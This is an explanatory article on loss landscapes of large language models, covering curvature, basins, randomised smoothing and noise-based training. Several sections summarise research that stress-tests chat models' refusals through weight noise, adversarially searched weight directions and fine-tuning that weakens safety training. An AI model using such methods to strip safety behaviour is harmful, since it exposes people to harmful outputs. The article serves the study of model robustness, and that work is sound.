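# Loss landscapes of large language models, and why small changes to weights or prompts can have large effects

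## What a loss landscape is, over weights and over text

A loss landscape describes how a neural network's performance changes as something about it varies. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers train it by running it over an enormous body of text, scoring its predictions with a single number called the loss, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. Each setting of the weights is a location, the loss is the altitude there, and a trained model lies somewhere low.

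The loss also forms a surface, though of a very different kind, when the weights stay fixed and the text that the model receives (the prompt) varies. Most small changes to a language model's weights or prompt do almost nothing, but some of the smallest change its behaviour completely. Part of the explanation is the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions.

### From text to a loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into these tokens. The model has a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's embedding, which is thousands of numbers long in a large model. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text and produces a new list of numbers at every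 position. The list at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

To write text, a program has to pick a token from those probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The rule involves no randomness, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in their scores can change which one it picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

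The usual loss is the cross-entropy. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next. If the model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.07. The loss would be 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and 11.5 if it spread the probability evenly over 100,000 tokens.

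Whoever defines the loss chooses which tokens count. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) trained a model further on programming tasks and counted only the tokens of the solution, not those of the prompt. A model therefore has a separate landscape for each choice of text and of which tokens to score. "The" landscape usually means the one for the training loss.

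### Two landscapes

The loss is an average over examples, L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), where θ is all the weights together and ℓ is the loss on one of m examples with input xᵢ and correct output yᵢ. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) used this form for image classifiers, and the same form applies to text. The weight landscape shows how the loss changes as θ varies and the examples stay fixed. In the prompt landscape, the input text varies instead, and the height is either the loss on a desired reply or a score on a task.

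Weights vary continuously. Any weight can go up or down by a thousandth or a millionth, and so can any combination of weights at once, which means that a small step exists in every direction. (Computers round the weights, so strictly speaking there is a smallest step, but it is typically under one per cent of the weight's size.)

Text, unlike weights, can change only in discrete steps, because no token lies halfway between two vocabulary entries. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token prompt has about two million neighbours that differ from it in exactly one token, and no other prompt of the same length is closer. Each replacement swaps one embedding for another, and the size of the change depends on the distance between them. An edit that looks trivial to a person can therefore change the model's input a lot. A typing error may also make the tokeniser split a familiar word into two or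 three unfamiliar pieces, which replaces the word's original embedding with several others and shifts all the later tokens by a place or two.

The two landscapes are connected because the embedding table is part of the weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that a model that is fragile under some change to its embedding weights must also be fragile under some change to its input. Changing the table shifts the numbers that enter the first layer, and mixtures of token embeddings can produce any such shift, so some change of input would have the same effect. The mathematics seems fine, but the resulting input is a mixture of tokens that in general matches no real text. Only experiments on real prompts can show whether actual words can trigger the same fragility.

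### Slope and curvature

At any point in the weight landscape, each weight has a slope, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight moves and the others stay fixed. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and training consists mostly of moving the weights in the opposite direction. Once the gradient is known, it takes little compute to estimate how a change to the weights will affect the loss. Multiplying each weight's slope by its change and adding the products gives the first-order estimate.

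The estimate is good for short steps but can be badly wrong for long ones, because the slope changes along the way. Suppose the slope in some direction is −2 and the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is a constant 6. For a step of 0.1, the estimate is a fall of 0.2. Curvature adds half of 6 times 0.1 squared, or 0.03, so the true fall is 0.17. For a step of 1, the estimate is a fall of 2, but curvature adds 3, so the loss rises by 1. A step in the weights can always be shortened until the estimate holds, but a step from one token to another can't, because the distance between them is fixed.

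The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of a loss surface in many dimensions. Its entry for a pair of weights is the rate at which the slope along one changes as the other changes. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, but there is always a set of perpendicular directions along which the curvatures act separately. These directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvature along each is its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that the surface bends upward in that direction, like a bowl, and a negative one means that it bends downward. A point with zero slope and eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle.

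The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, describe it as the worst-case curvature at a point and show how the curvature along any one direction relates to it. For example, the curvature along the gradient is an average of all the eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared overlap between the gradient and the corresponding eigenvector. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the curvature along any direction is at most the sharpness, and it gets close to the sharpness only when the direction nearly aligns with the top eigenvector.

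A basin is a region around a model's weights within which its performance stays nearly the same. A precise definition must specify a tolerance for how much performance can drop and, as the next example shows, the direction in which the weights change.

### Random steps against the sharpest step

In an invented example, a model with one million weights is at a point where the slope of the loss is zero. The Hessian has curvature 100 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the other 999,990. How much does the loss rise after a step of length 1?

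Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, give the formula that applies near such a point:

L(θ + Δ) = L(θ) + ½ Σ κᵢ Δᵢ²

Here κᵢ is the curvature along the i-th eigenvector and Δᵢ is the part of the step along it. For a step of length 1, the squares Δᵢ² add up to 1. If the direction is random, the squares all have the same average, one millionth, so the expected rise is half the average eigenvalue. If the step runs along the sharpest eigenvector, one square is 1, the rest are 0, and the rise is half the largest eigenvalue.

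- Sum of the eigenvalues: 10 × 100 + 999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,100
- Average eigenvalue: 1,100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0011
- Average rise in a random direction: ½ × 0.0011 = 0.00055
- Rise in the sharpest direction: ½ × 100 = 50

The two steps have the same length, but one raises the loss about 90,000 times as much as the other. The sizes of the individual weight changes would not necessarily show which step is the harmful one. A step of length 1 spread evenly over a million weights moves each by only 0.001, and a sharp direction may be an even spread like this with a particular pattern of plus and minus signs. Even the random step, which barely overlaps with the ten sharp directions, gets about 91% of its tiny rise in loss from them.

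The formula would stop applying long before the loss rose by 50. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of only 11.5, so the model would already be ruined by then. The same contrast appears with shorter steps. A step of length 0.1 in the sharpest direction raises the loss by 0.5, which is a serious drop in quality, while one in a random direction raises it by about 0.000005.

The example also shows why a basin has no single width. If a rise of 0.01 in the loss is tolerable, a typical random step can be about 4.3 long, a step along one of the flat eigenvectors about 14, and a step along a sharp one at most 0.014. Someone who tested this model only with random changes would conclude that the basin is wide, which is true in nearly every direction.

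Researchers have repeatedly found a similar shape in real networks. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) recounts their finding that the Hessian of a trained network has a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers. In classifiers, the number of outliers is close to the number of classes. A common explanation for the bulk is that the network has more weights than training examples to determine them. Arjevani objects that the bulk persists even when the examples far outnumber the weights, and attributes it to hidden symmetries instead. His detailed analysis covers small networks, partly because exact computation is infeasible for large ones.

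There is less evidence for language models. Researchers compute the Hessian's effect on one chosen direction at a time instead of writing out the full matrix. Granziol and Juarev do this by measuring the gradient slightly ahead of the model's position and slightly behind it, then dividing the difference by the distance between the two points. On Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights, the spectrum they measured depended partly on the size of the displacement. They found clear outliers when it was between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 or 0.01 the outliers disappeared and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. Too small a displacement leaves mostly rounding noise, and too large a one averages over changes in the curvature.

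They also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion weights, which they believe is the first such estimate at that scale. It contained very large negative eigenvalues, meaning that directions of steep descent remain. The estimate rests on ten iterations and on text cut to 64 tokens, and they call the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. Even so, it suggests that a real model can have a low loss without being at a minimum. Theoretical work often assumes a simpler landscape for convenience. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, models the late phase of training as a bowl in which every eigenvalue is positive.

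Measuring sharpness takes a lot of computation. According to Kalra and colleagues, the standard methods can need hundreds of passes, sometimes fail to converge, and are often incompatible with the fast software that large models run on, which tends not to support second derivatives. Most studies have therefore used networks of around ten million weights.

### Drawing a slice, and what it hides

People can't plot a surface over a billion dimensions, so they plot a slice of it. They choose a direction δ, a list with one number for each weight, then move the model's weights θ along it and plot the loss L(θ + αδ) against α. The point at α = 0 is the original model's loss. Two directions give a surface, L(θ + αδ + βη). Most of the mountain-like pictures in articles on this subject are plots of this kind, with δ and η drawn at random.

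Distances on the horizontal axis of a loss plot can mislead because their effect depends on the scale of the weights. In networks with rectified units (which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero), one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10, divide those of the next by 10, and get exactly the same outputs. But a step of length 1 is now a much smaller relative change to the first layer and a much larger one to the second. Li and colleagues showed how this affects plots by training an image classifier twice, with 128 images per update and with 8,192, and plotting the loss between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide, although the small-batch network still did better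 on new images. The apparent widths mainly reflected the size of the weights.

Their remedy, filter normalisation, rescales each network unit's part of the random direction to the same length as that unit's weights. A step then changes every unit's weights by roughly the same proportion. After this correction, the differences between the two solutions became subtle, and the flatter-looking one also had the lower test error.

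Rescaling does not help with choosing the direction of a slice. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions are almost at right angles. The typical cosine between them is about √(2/(πn)), which for a million weights is 0.0008. A random slice therefore shows almost nothing of how the loss changes along any particular direction. When Li and colleagues plotted the path of training on random axes, the path hardly moved, whereas two axes fitted to the path captured between 40% and 90% of its variation.

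Random slices also hide saddles. The curvature of a random slice reflects the average eigenvalue, so a few downward-bending directions are hard to see among many upward-bending ones. Böttcher and Wheeler built a test saddle with 1,000 upward-bending directions and somewhat fewer downward-bending ones, then cut 10,000 random two-dimensional slices through it. About 0.5% of the slices showed a saddle, and most of the rest looked like the bottom of a bowl.

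They found the same in trained image classifiers. In ResNet-56, which has 855,770 weights, the eigenvalues ran from −16.4 to 5,007.9. Random slices showed a minimum, but a slice along the two extreme eigenvectors showed the loss still falling on one side. In DenseNet-121, which has about seven million weights, the eigenvalues ran from −109.1 to 1,937.5. Moving the weights along the downward direction cut the training loss to less than a tenth of its previous value, but the resulting network did badly on images it had not seen.

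Li and colleagues had also cautioned that a bowl-shaped slice shows only that the upward curvatures dominate. They checked the extreme eigenvalues across their plots and concluded that they had missed no major feature, because in the bowl-shaped regions the negative eigenvalues stayed below 1% of the size of the positive ones. Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56 is also below 1%, but their DenseNet is nearer 6%. The two papers disagree about whether a two-dimensional slice averages the curvatures of the full surface or the entries of its Hessian. In either case, a random slice gives a fair estimate of what most changes do but is nearly useless for finding the exceptions.

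### A smooth loss and a score that jumps

So far, the height of the landscape has been the loss, which varies smoothly with the weights. Many studies instead plot a pass/fail score, the share of answers judged correct, which can change abruptly where the loss changes gradually.

A model might give the right answer to a two-choice question a probability of 0.51 and the wrong answer 0.49, so greedy decoding outputs the right one. If a slight change to the weights or the prompt lowers the right answer's probability to 0.49, the loss rises only from 0.67 to 0.71, but the model now outputs the wrong answer and its score on the question drops from 1 to 0.

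The loss can also rise considerably without changing the score. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 such questions, and a growing change lowers that probability. As it falls from 0.9 to 0.51, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.67 and the score stays at 100%. As it falls by another 0.02, to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.04 and the score drops to 0%. A plot of the error rate would show a flat floor and then a steep wall. In practice the margins vary from question to question, which makes the drop in score more gradual, but the plot will still have a floor if most margins are comfortable.

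Chen and colleagues chose the score because they considered it a direct measure of whether a capability survives. They inverted it and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so that lower is better, as with a loss. In the resulting plots, large models sit in basins with very flat floors. When they used the probability of the correct text instead, the landscape was smooth and continuous.

Chen and colleagues grant that greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, contributes to the shape of the basins, but they deny that it fully explains them. They report that even under greedy decoding, the model's sentences often change in structure within a basin while the final answer stays right, so the top token must have changed at some point without doing harm. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model keeps printing the same words throughout a basin. Thresholds still play a part, because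 a grader that accepts any wording with the right final answer is also a threshold, though a more lenient one.

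## Random and chosen changes to all the weights

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a basin around the weights of chat models by testing how reliably the models refused harmful requests. They moved all the weights of four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) in a random direction. They scaled the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a step of 0.1 meant a change one tenth that size. After each step, they gave the model 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and searched its replies for common refusal phrases.

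The models kept refusing when the noise added to their weights was small. With more noise they stopped, and the change was almost as abrupt as a step. They still wrote fluent text at that point, and produced gibberish only once the noise vector was more than half as long as the weight vector.

Testing the models only at their original weights would not reveal any of this. At those weights, each of the four models refused at least 97% of AdvBench's full set of 520 requests, but their average safety over the surrounding region differed enough for Peng and colleagues to rank them, with Llama-3 first and Vicuna last. The average also depended on the prompt. Giving an early version of Mistral the safety instructions Meta wrote for Llama-2 raised its average from 74 to 86 out of 100.

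Performance on mathematics, history and policy questions, by contrast, was best at the original weights and declined gradually with distance from them. Peng and colleagues concluded that the flat floor was unique to safety, but Chen and colleagues, who built on their work, found flat floors for other abilities too.

### Random directions

Chen and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model of similar size. They used AdvBench and three tests of ability: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). To take a random step, they added a separate random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a small standard deviation α, so a single weight typically changes by about α.

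In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at a perfect 1 up to an α of 0.001. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the MMLU score at 0.76 up to 0.0015. Programming was more fragile:

| Noise per weight (α) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

The score falls gradually at first, losing 0.14 as the noise rises from 0 to 0.004. It then falls sharply, losing the remaining 0.74 as the noise rises to 0.006.

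The most fragile ability varies by model. In Llama and Qwen, the programming basin was narrower than the basin for general ability, while in Mistral the safety basin was the narrow one. Chen and colleagues suggest that pre-training, the long first phase on general text, creates a broad basin for basic language, and that later training adds narrower ones for particular skills. They found the same kind of basin in three models that also accept images, and in those models the ability to read text in pictures survived the most noise.

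Larger models have wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had hardly any flat floor. The 7-billion model had a clear one, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion model. The length of a random step is the noise per weight times the square root of the number of weights. So if a model has over four times as many weights and tolerates twice the noise on each, it can tolerate a step about four times as long.

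Chen and colleagues added the same amount of noise to every weight, whatever its size. A difference in basin width between two models could therefore partly reflect the size of their weights, as it did in Li and colleagues' image classifiers. But Peng and colleagues scaled their noise to the size of the weights and also found a wider basin in a larger model, so larger models probably do have wider basins.

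Each of these plots follows a single random direction through a space of billions of dimensions. To show that the direction is typical, Chen and colleagues drew random directions, counted how often the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B stayed exactly the same, and computed a confidence interval for the true share. As in an opinion poll, the precision depends on the size of the sample, which they give as 100,000, and not on the size of the population. They state with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions stay in the basin at a noise level of 0.01, and over 65% at 0.02.

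The noise levels in this result are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The same model's programming score falls to zero at a noise level of 0.006, and the paper reports that its safety score stays perfect only up to 0.001. The test is therefore better evidence that most directions behave alike than that the basin has any particular width. It also can't detect exceptions that make up a minute share of all directions, because a sample won't include any.

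### The worst direction

Chen and colleagues found such exceptions by searching for them with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, run in reverse. Each adjustment to the direction made a step along it more harmful. After every adjustment they rescaled the direction to the length of a typical random one, so that the added harm could not come from longer steps.

In every model they tested, all four scores had already collapsed at the shortest step on the plot, so the curves overlap exactly. The collapse must begin somewhere between the original weights and that step, but the plot does not show where. A search like this also finds a very bad direction, not necessarily the worst, so in another direction the scores could collapse even closer to the original weights.

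Chen and colleagues compare the cliff to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier names the wrong object. Mathematical work on adversarial examples suggests that a network with very many dimensions will almost always have some damaging direction, even though a random step is very unlikely to follow it. If so, a large model's extra dimensions may make its worst direction more harmful even as its basin in random directions widens.

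### The directions that fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that is neither random nor chosen to do damage. Chen and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. They rescaled it to the length of a random direction and measured the scores at points along it.

The line from Qwen2.5-7B towards its developers' version for very long documents looked much like a random direction. The basin was narrower and steeper along the line towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers that differs more from the original training data. Some fine-tuning quickly weakens safety training. Along the line of one such run, the safety score collapsed early while the other three scores held, so a step can leave the basin for one ability while staying inside it for others. Peng and colleagues saved the weights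 of Llama-2 after each pass through the data in a similar run, and found that the model's path led out of the safety basin.

Fine-tuning can move a model's weights much less than the random noise needed to reach the edge of its basin. Chen and colleagues put the length of that noise at about 251 for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The chat model was 26 away from the version before chat training and 152 away from the long-document version. A separately trained mathematics model of the same size was 1,821 away.

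They conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. One of their own entries, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from Qwen's mathematics model, doesn't fit, because it lies 359 from its starting point. A bigger difficulty is that the length of a displacement is a poor guide to the damage it does. The shortest one they list, 0.071, comes from the kind of fine-tuning that weakens safety training.

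### What random noise can guarantee

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage that any change to the weights can do, including the worst. They use randomised smoothing, a technique from work on adversarial images. Instead of scoring the model at one point, they average the score over many copies with random noise of size σ on every weight. If the average around the original weights is p, and fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance ‖Δθ‖ in any direction, the average around the new weights is at least

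Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the model's weights. When the weights move a short distance, the old and new clouds overlap so much that their averages can't differ greatly, however jagged the landscape is.

For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, they report a p of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The figures below are not theirs but come from putting those two values into their formula. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so:

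- after a displacement of 0.001, the guaranteed average score is Φ(1.28 − 0.33) = 0.83
- after 0.003, it is Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61
- after about 0.0038, it is Φ(0) = 0.5
- after 0.01, it is Φ(1.28 − 3.33) = 0.02

The model has 7.6 billion weights, so the random noise has a length of about 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or 260. The model keeps an average score of 0.9 under random changes of this length, but the guarantee falls to a half at a length of 0.0038, which is nearly 70,000 times shorter.

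A simple landscape, for which the formula is exact, shows that these two numbers are compatible. Suppose a flat boundary separates working models from broken ones, and 90% of the noisy copies fall on the working side. Noise of length 260 spreads over 7.6 billion perpendicular directions, so it moves the model about 0.003 along any one of them, including the direction to the boundary. For 10% of the copies to cross, the boundary must be 1.28 × 0.003, or 0.0038, away. A step of 0.0038 straight towards the boundary would put the model on it, and half of the noisy copies made from there would fail.

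So a model can withstand long random steps and still have a cliff very close by, because surviving random noise rules out a cliff only within a distance comparable to the noise on a single weight. The ratio of the step length to that distance depends on the number of weights and on p but not on σ, so it would stay the same if the correct σ were 0.03, the value Chen and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper.

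Every fine-tuning run they measured moved the weights beyond the guaranteed radius. Even the shortest, at 0.071, went about 18 times as far as the guarantee allows. They acknowledge this and explain that ordinary fine-tuning can go much further without harm because it doesn't follow the worst direction. They put the guaranteed radius at 0.01, but by the same formula, keeping the score above a half at that radius would require a starting average of about 0.9996. With p = 0.9, covering the longer Alpaca run would require a basin with σ of about 2.5, roughly 800 times the measured width. The guarantee also applies to the average over noisy copies, not to the original model. In practice, a developer would add one random draw of noise to the weights and use that copy.

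### Is the basin a product of the scoring?

The flat floors depend on the pass/fail score. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why their results disagree with those of Peng and colleagues. They say that Peng and colleagues tested ability by measuring likelihood, which was bound to show a gradual decline.

They argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect because the wording of answers changes within it. Their evidence comes from a small experiment in which they gave Qwen2.5-7B one harmful request, first with its original weights and then in nine copies with noise of 0.01 added to the weights. All the copies refused, but some gave different reasons, one opened with a shorter refusal before explaining why, and another offered advice on computer security instead.

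But this is a single request, and refusal is an easy test to pass because many different sentences count as a refusal. A proof or a program would be a harder test, since one wrong symbol can spoil it. The programming score gets gradually worse even under small changes to the weights, which suggests that less of the model's performance would survive on such tasks.

They also offer two conjectures about why the floors are so wide. First, basins tend to be wider for easier tests, perhaps because training reaches flat regions sooner on easy tasks. Second, many settings of a large network's weights compute the same thing, and these settings may lie close enough to merge into one region. For example, rotating two of the matrices in an attention layer together doesn't change the output. The paper doesn't test either conjecture directly.

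### From robust weights to robust inputs

As the introduction to the two landscapes explained, fragile embedding weights imply some fragile input. Chen and colleagues also argue that robust weights imply robust inputs. Replacing every "cat" in a prompt with "dog" gives the model the same numbers as keeping the prompt and overwriting the embedding of "cat" in the model's table with that of "dog". The edit is thus equivalent to a change in the weights, so the smoothing formula applies, with the distance between the two embeddings as ‖Δθ‖. For several replacements, ‖Δθ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

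The argument covers only the first layer, where the embeddings enter, and it is useful only if the combined distance between the old and new embeddings is tiny. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, that distance would again have to stay below 0.0038. Some pairs of tokens are close together, such as "hi" with and without a space before it, or certain punctuation marks. Chen and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of replacements have a negligible effect, and they call the analysis heuristic. The analysis also doesn't apply to edits that change how the tokeniser splits the text, as many typing errors and odd capitals do.

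Finding a region where the model is robust to changes in its weights therefore gives almost no assurance about ordinary edits to a prompt. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that larger models must better resist prompts designed to get around their safety training, because their basins are wider. They infer this from the formula and do not test it on such prompts.

### Training a model to tolerate noise

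If wide basins are useful, one could train for them directly. Chen and colleagues do this with a method they call GO (Gaussian-augmented optimiser). At each training step, they add random noise to the weights, compute the gradient at the noisy weights, and use it to update the original weights. Training therefore reduces the average loss in a neighbourhood around the weights, not only the loss at one point.

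They trained a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights in this way, using noise of 0.01, and compared it with an ordinary model trained by AdamW, a standard optimiser. After runs of 40,000 steps, adding noise of 0.035 to the weights raised the ordinary model's loss from 3.05 to 7.41 and the GO model's from 3.11 to 3.52. In a longer run, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the ordinary model's loss on its original kind of text from 2.94 to 3.49, and the GO model's from 2.97 to 3.37. The GO model started slightly worse but forgot less, and it learned the new material at nearly the same rate.

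Chen and colleagues justify the method by claiming that fine-tuning meant to improve a model should harm it less than random noise does, so the damage from noise is an upper limit. Their figures show that this is false for changes of equal length. When they fine-tuned the ordinary model on C4, a collection of web text, the largest change they tested raised its loss on the original text to 8.53. By the units in their table, that change was a hundredth as long as the random noise that raised the loss to 7.41.

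Models that tolerated noise better did not always tolerate fine-tuning better either. One model was trained with a form of dropout, which puts noise on the hidden states instead of the weights. Its loss under noise was 4.97, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model, but its loss after fine-tuning on C4 was higher, at 10.42 compared with 8.53. GO reduced the loss after fine-tuning to 6.69, but a wide basin may not be the only reason.

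The experiment also used a very small model. It has a quarter as many weights as the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model that showed hardly any basin, and Chen and colleagues measured its landscape by the loss rather than by a pass/fail score. The experiment therefore does not show whether noisy training would widen the flat floors of a large model. They say they do not know whether basins become easier or harder to widen as models grow, or whether the method's side effects would stay harmless. They plan a test on models with 7 billion weights.

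### Improved models near the original weights

Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that small random changes to a model's weights often help it, whereas a flat floor suggests that such changes would neither help nor harm it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, made 1,000 noisy copies of each using noise of 0.005, and tested the copies on reasoning tasks. They define the "solution density" as the probability that a random copy beats the original by at least a given margin. The density rose steadily with model size for several choices of margin.

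The improved copies were specialists. When Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, from mathematics to chemistry and story writing, a copy's rank on one task was only weakly related to its rank on another, and the relation was even weaker in larger models. Pre-training minimises the loss over many tasks at once, so the overall loss can be nearly flat even while the score on each task rises when the weights move in some directions and falls when they move in others.

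The effect also appeared in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Before any training, adding noise to its weights hardly changed the predictions. After training on a mix of straight lines, waves and other shapes, different noisy copies continued the same line in different ways, and some were better than the original. When the network was trained only on straight lines, it continued them almost perfectly, and noise could not improve it. The effect seems to depend on variety in the training data.

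Gan and Isola used this to adapt models without gradients. Their method makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, it scored 86.7% on GSM8K. But 19.0 points of that came from questions the original model had solved but answered in a format the strict grader rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. The method did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and it scored close to zero on untrained networks.

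Chen and colleagues found that noise at a level of 0.005 reduced Qwen2.5-7B's programming score to about half, which seems to conflict with the finding that many nearby models are better. The two studies mostly used different tasks, which may explain the difference, since a copy can be worse at programming and better at arithmetic. Their noise levels may also not be directly comparable.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and tested whether they depended on the surrounding weights. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, voting among noisy copies raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to a single component of the model's first layer recovered at least 85% of that gain. They then left the weights unchanged and made each copy by adding a different random number to each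 token's score. These numbers stayed fixed throughout, so each copy consistently favoured some words slightly. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with noise in all the weights.

Their explanation is that the noise produces varied answers, the selection removes poor copies, and the vote cancels many of the remaining errors. Sampling 50 answers from the unchanged model and taking a vote reached 77.7% on the same problems. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose varied answers were too often wrong for a vote alone to help.

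Dufour and colleagues also checked whether noise in the weights acts like noise in the output scores. They used the first-order estimate, which relies only on the slopes at the original weights, to predict where a noisy copy would choose a different token. The estimate reproduced 89.7% of the changes at their usual noise level of 0.001, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. The model's response is therefore almost linear when the noise is small. But Gan and Isola measured their densities at 0.005, where the estimate would miss more than half of the changes, at least in the model Dufour and colleagues tested. Most of the comparisons also use votes among 50 copies, whereas a density describes individual copies. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist near the original weights and claim only that the gains do not require it.

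*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers a reason why such crude changes can work. The researchers adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by learning one list of numbers per layer and adding it to the hidden state at every position, whatever the input. Average accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that learned over 200 times as many numbers in one of the models, reached 0.745. They infer that the models already had the abilities and needed only a constant shift in the hidden state, which random noise in the weights can sometimes supply. When they fine-tuned models with LoRA, the constant part of the change kept 92% of the gain for rules the models could already follow and 74% for arbitrary rules they could not have known, such as a letter cipher.

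## How training shapes the landscape around a model

The basins described so far surround finished models, but the landscape changes throughout training. Zhou and colleagues tracked this change in two small models based on Meta's LLaMA-2 design, with 93 million and 170 million weights. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using between 50 and 1,000 tokens per weight. (A common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing is about 20 tokens per weight.) During training, they repeatedly computed the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and plotted the loss along the same random direction.

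The sharpness is extremely low before the first update and jumps after it. It then falls steeply, and the slice along the random direction widens. The same early fall also occurred in GPT-2, in models with up to 530 million weights, and with other training algorithms.

### The limit on the learning rate

Sharpness matters during training because it limits the learning rate. Suppose the loss along one direction is L(x) = ½ax², where x is the distance from the lowest point and a is the curvature. The slope is ax. An update subtracts the slope times the learning rate η, so the new distance is

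x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each update thus multiplies the distance by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be below 2/a. If the curvature is 200, the limit is 0.01:

- at a learning rate of 0.004, the factor is 0.2 and the model quickly reaches the bottom
- at 0.009, it is −0.8, so the model jumps across the bottom each time but lands closer to it
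- at 0.01, it is −1, and the model jumps back and forth forever
- at 0.011, it is −1.2, and after ten updates the model is six times as far away as at the start

Zhou and colleagues compare two copies of a model with many weights, where the copies' weights differ by a small amount e. Near a given point, the gradients of the two copies differ by the Hessian H times e, so one update with learning rate η changes the difference to (I − ηH)e, where I is the identity matrix. Along each eigenvector of H, the difference is multiplied by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, sets the strictest limit on the learning rate, which must stay below 2/sharpness to keep the difference from growing along that eigenvector.

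The exact limit on sharpness depends on the training algorithm. With Polyak momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, the highest stable sharpness is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share carried over and η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a β of 0.9, the limit is 380, compared with 200 without momentum. AdamW, which Zhou and colleagues used, also gives each weight its own step size, so the limit depends on the eigenvalues of a rescaled Hessian.

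### Why training starts with small steps

Developers usually begin training with a tiny learning rate and raise it over the first few hundred or thousand updates. Zhou and colleagues explain this warm-up by the early fall in sharpness, since larger steps become stable only once the landscape has flattened.

To test this, they cut the warm-up to 16 updates and tried five peak learning rates from about 0.0005 to 0.008. In every run the loss stopped falling for a while around the end of the warm-up, and higher rates gave bigger spikes. The formula explains both the stall and the spikes. With a curvature of 200 and a learning rate of 0.0099, the distance shrinks by only 2% per update, so the model is stable but makes little progress.

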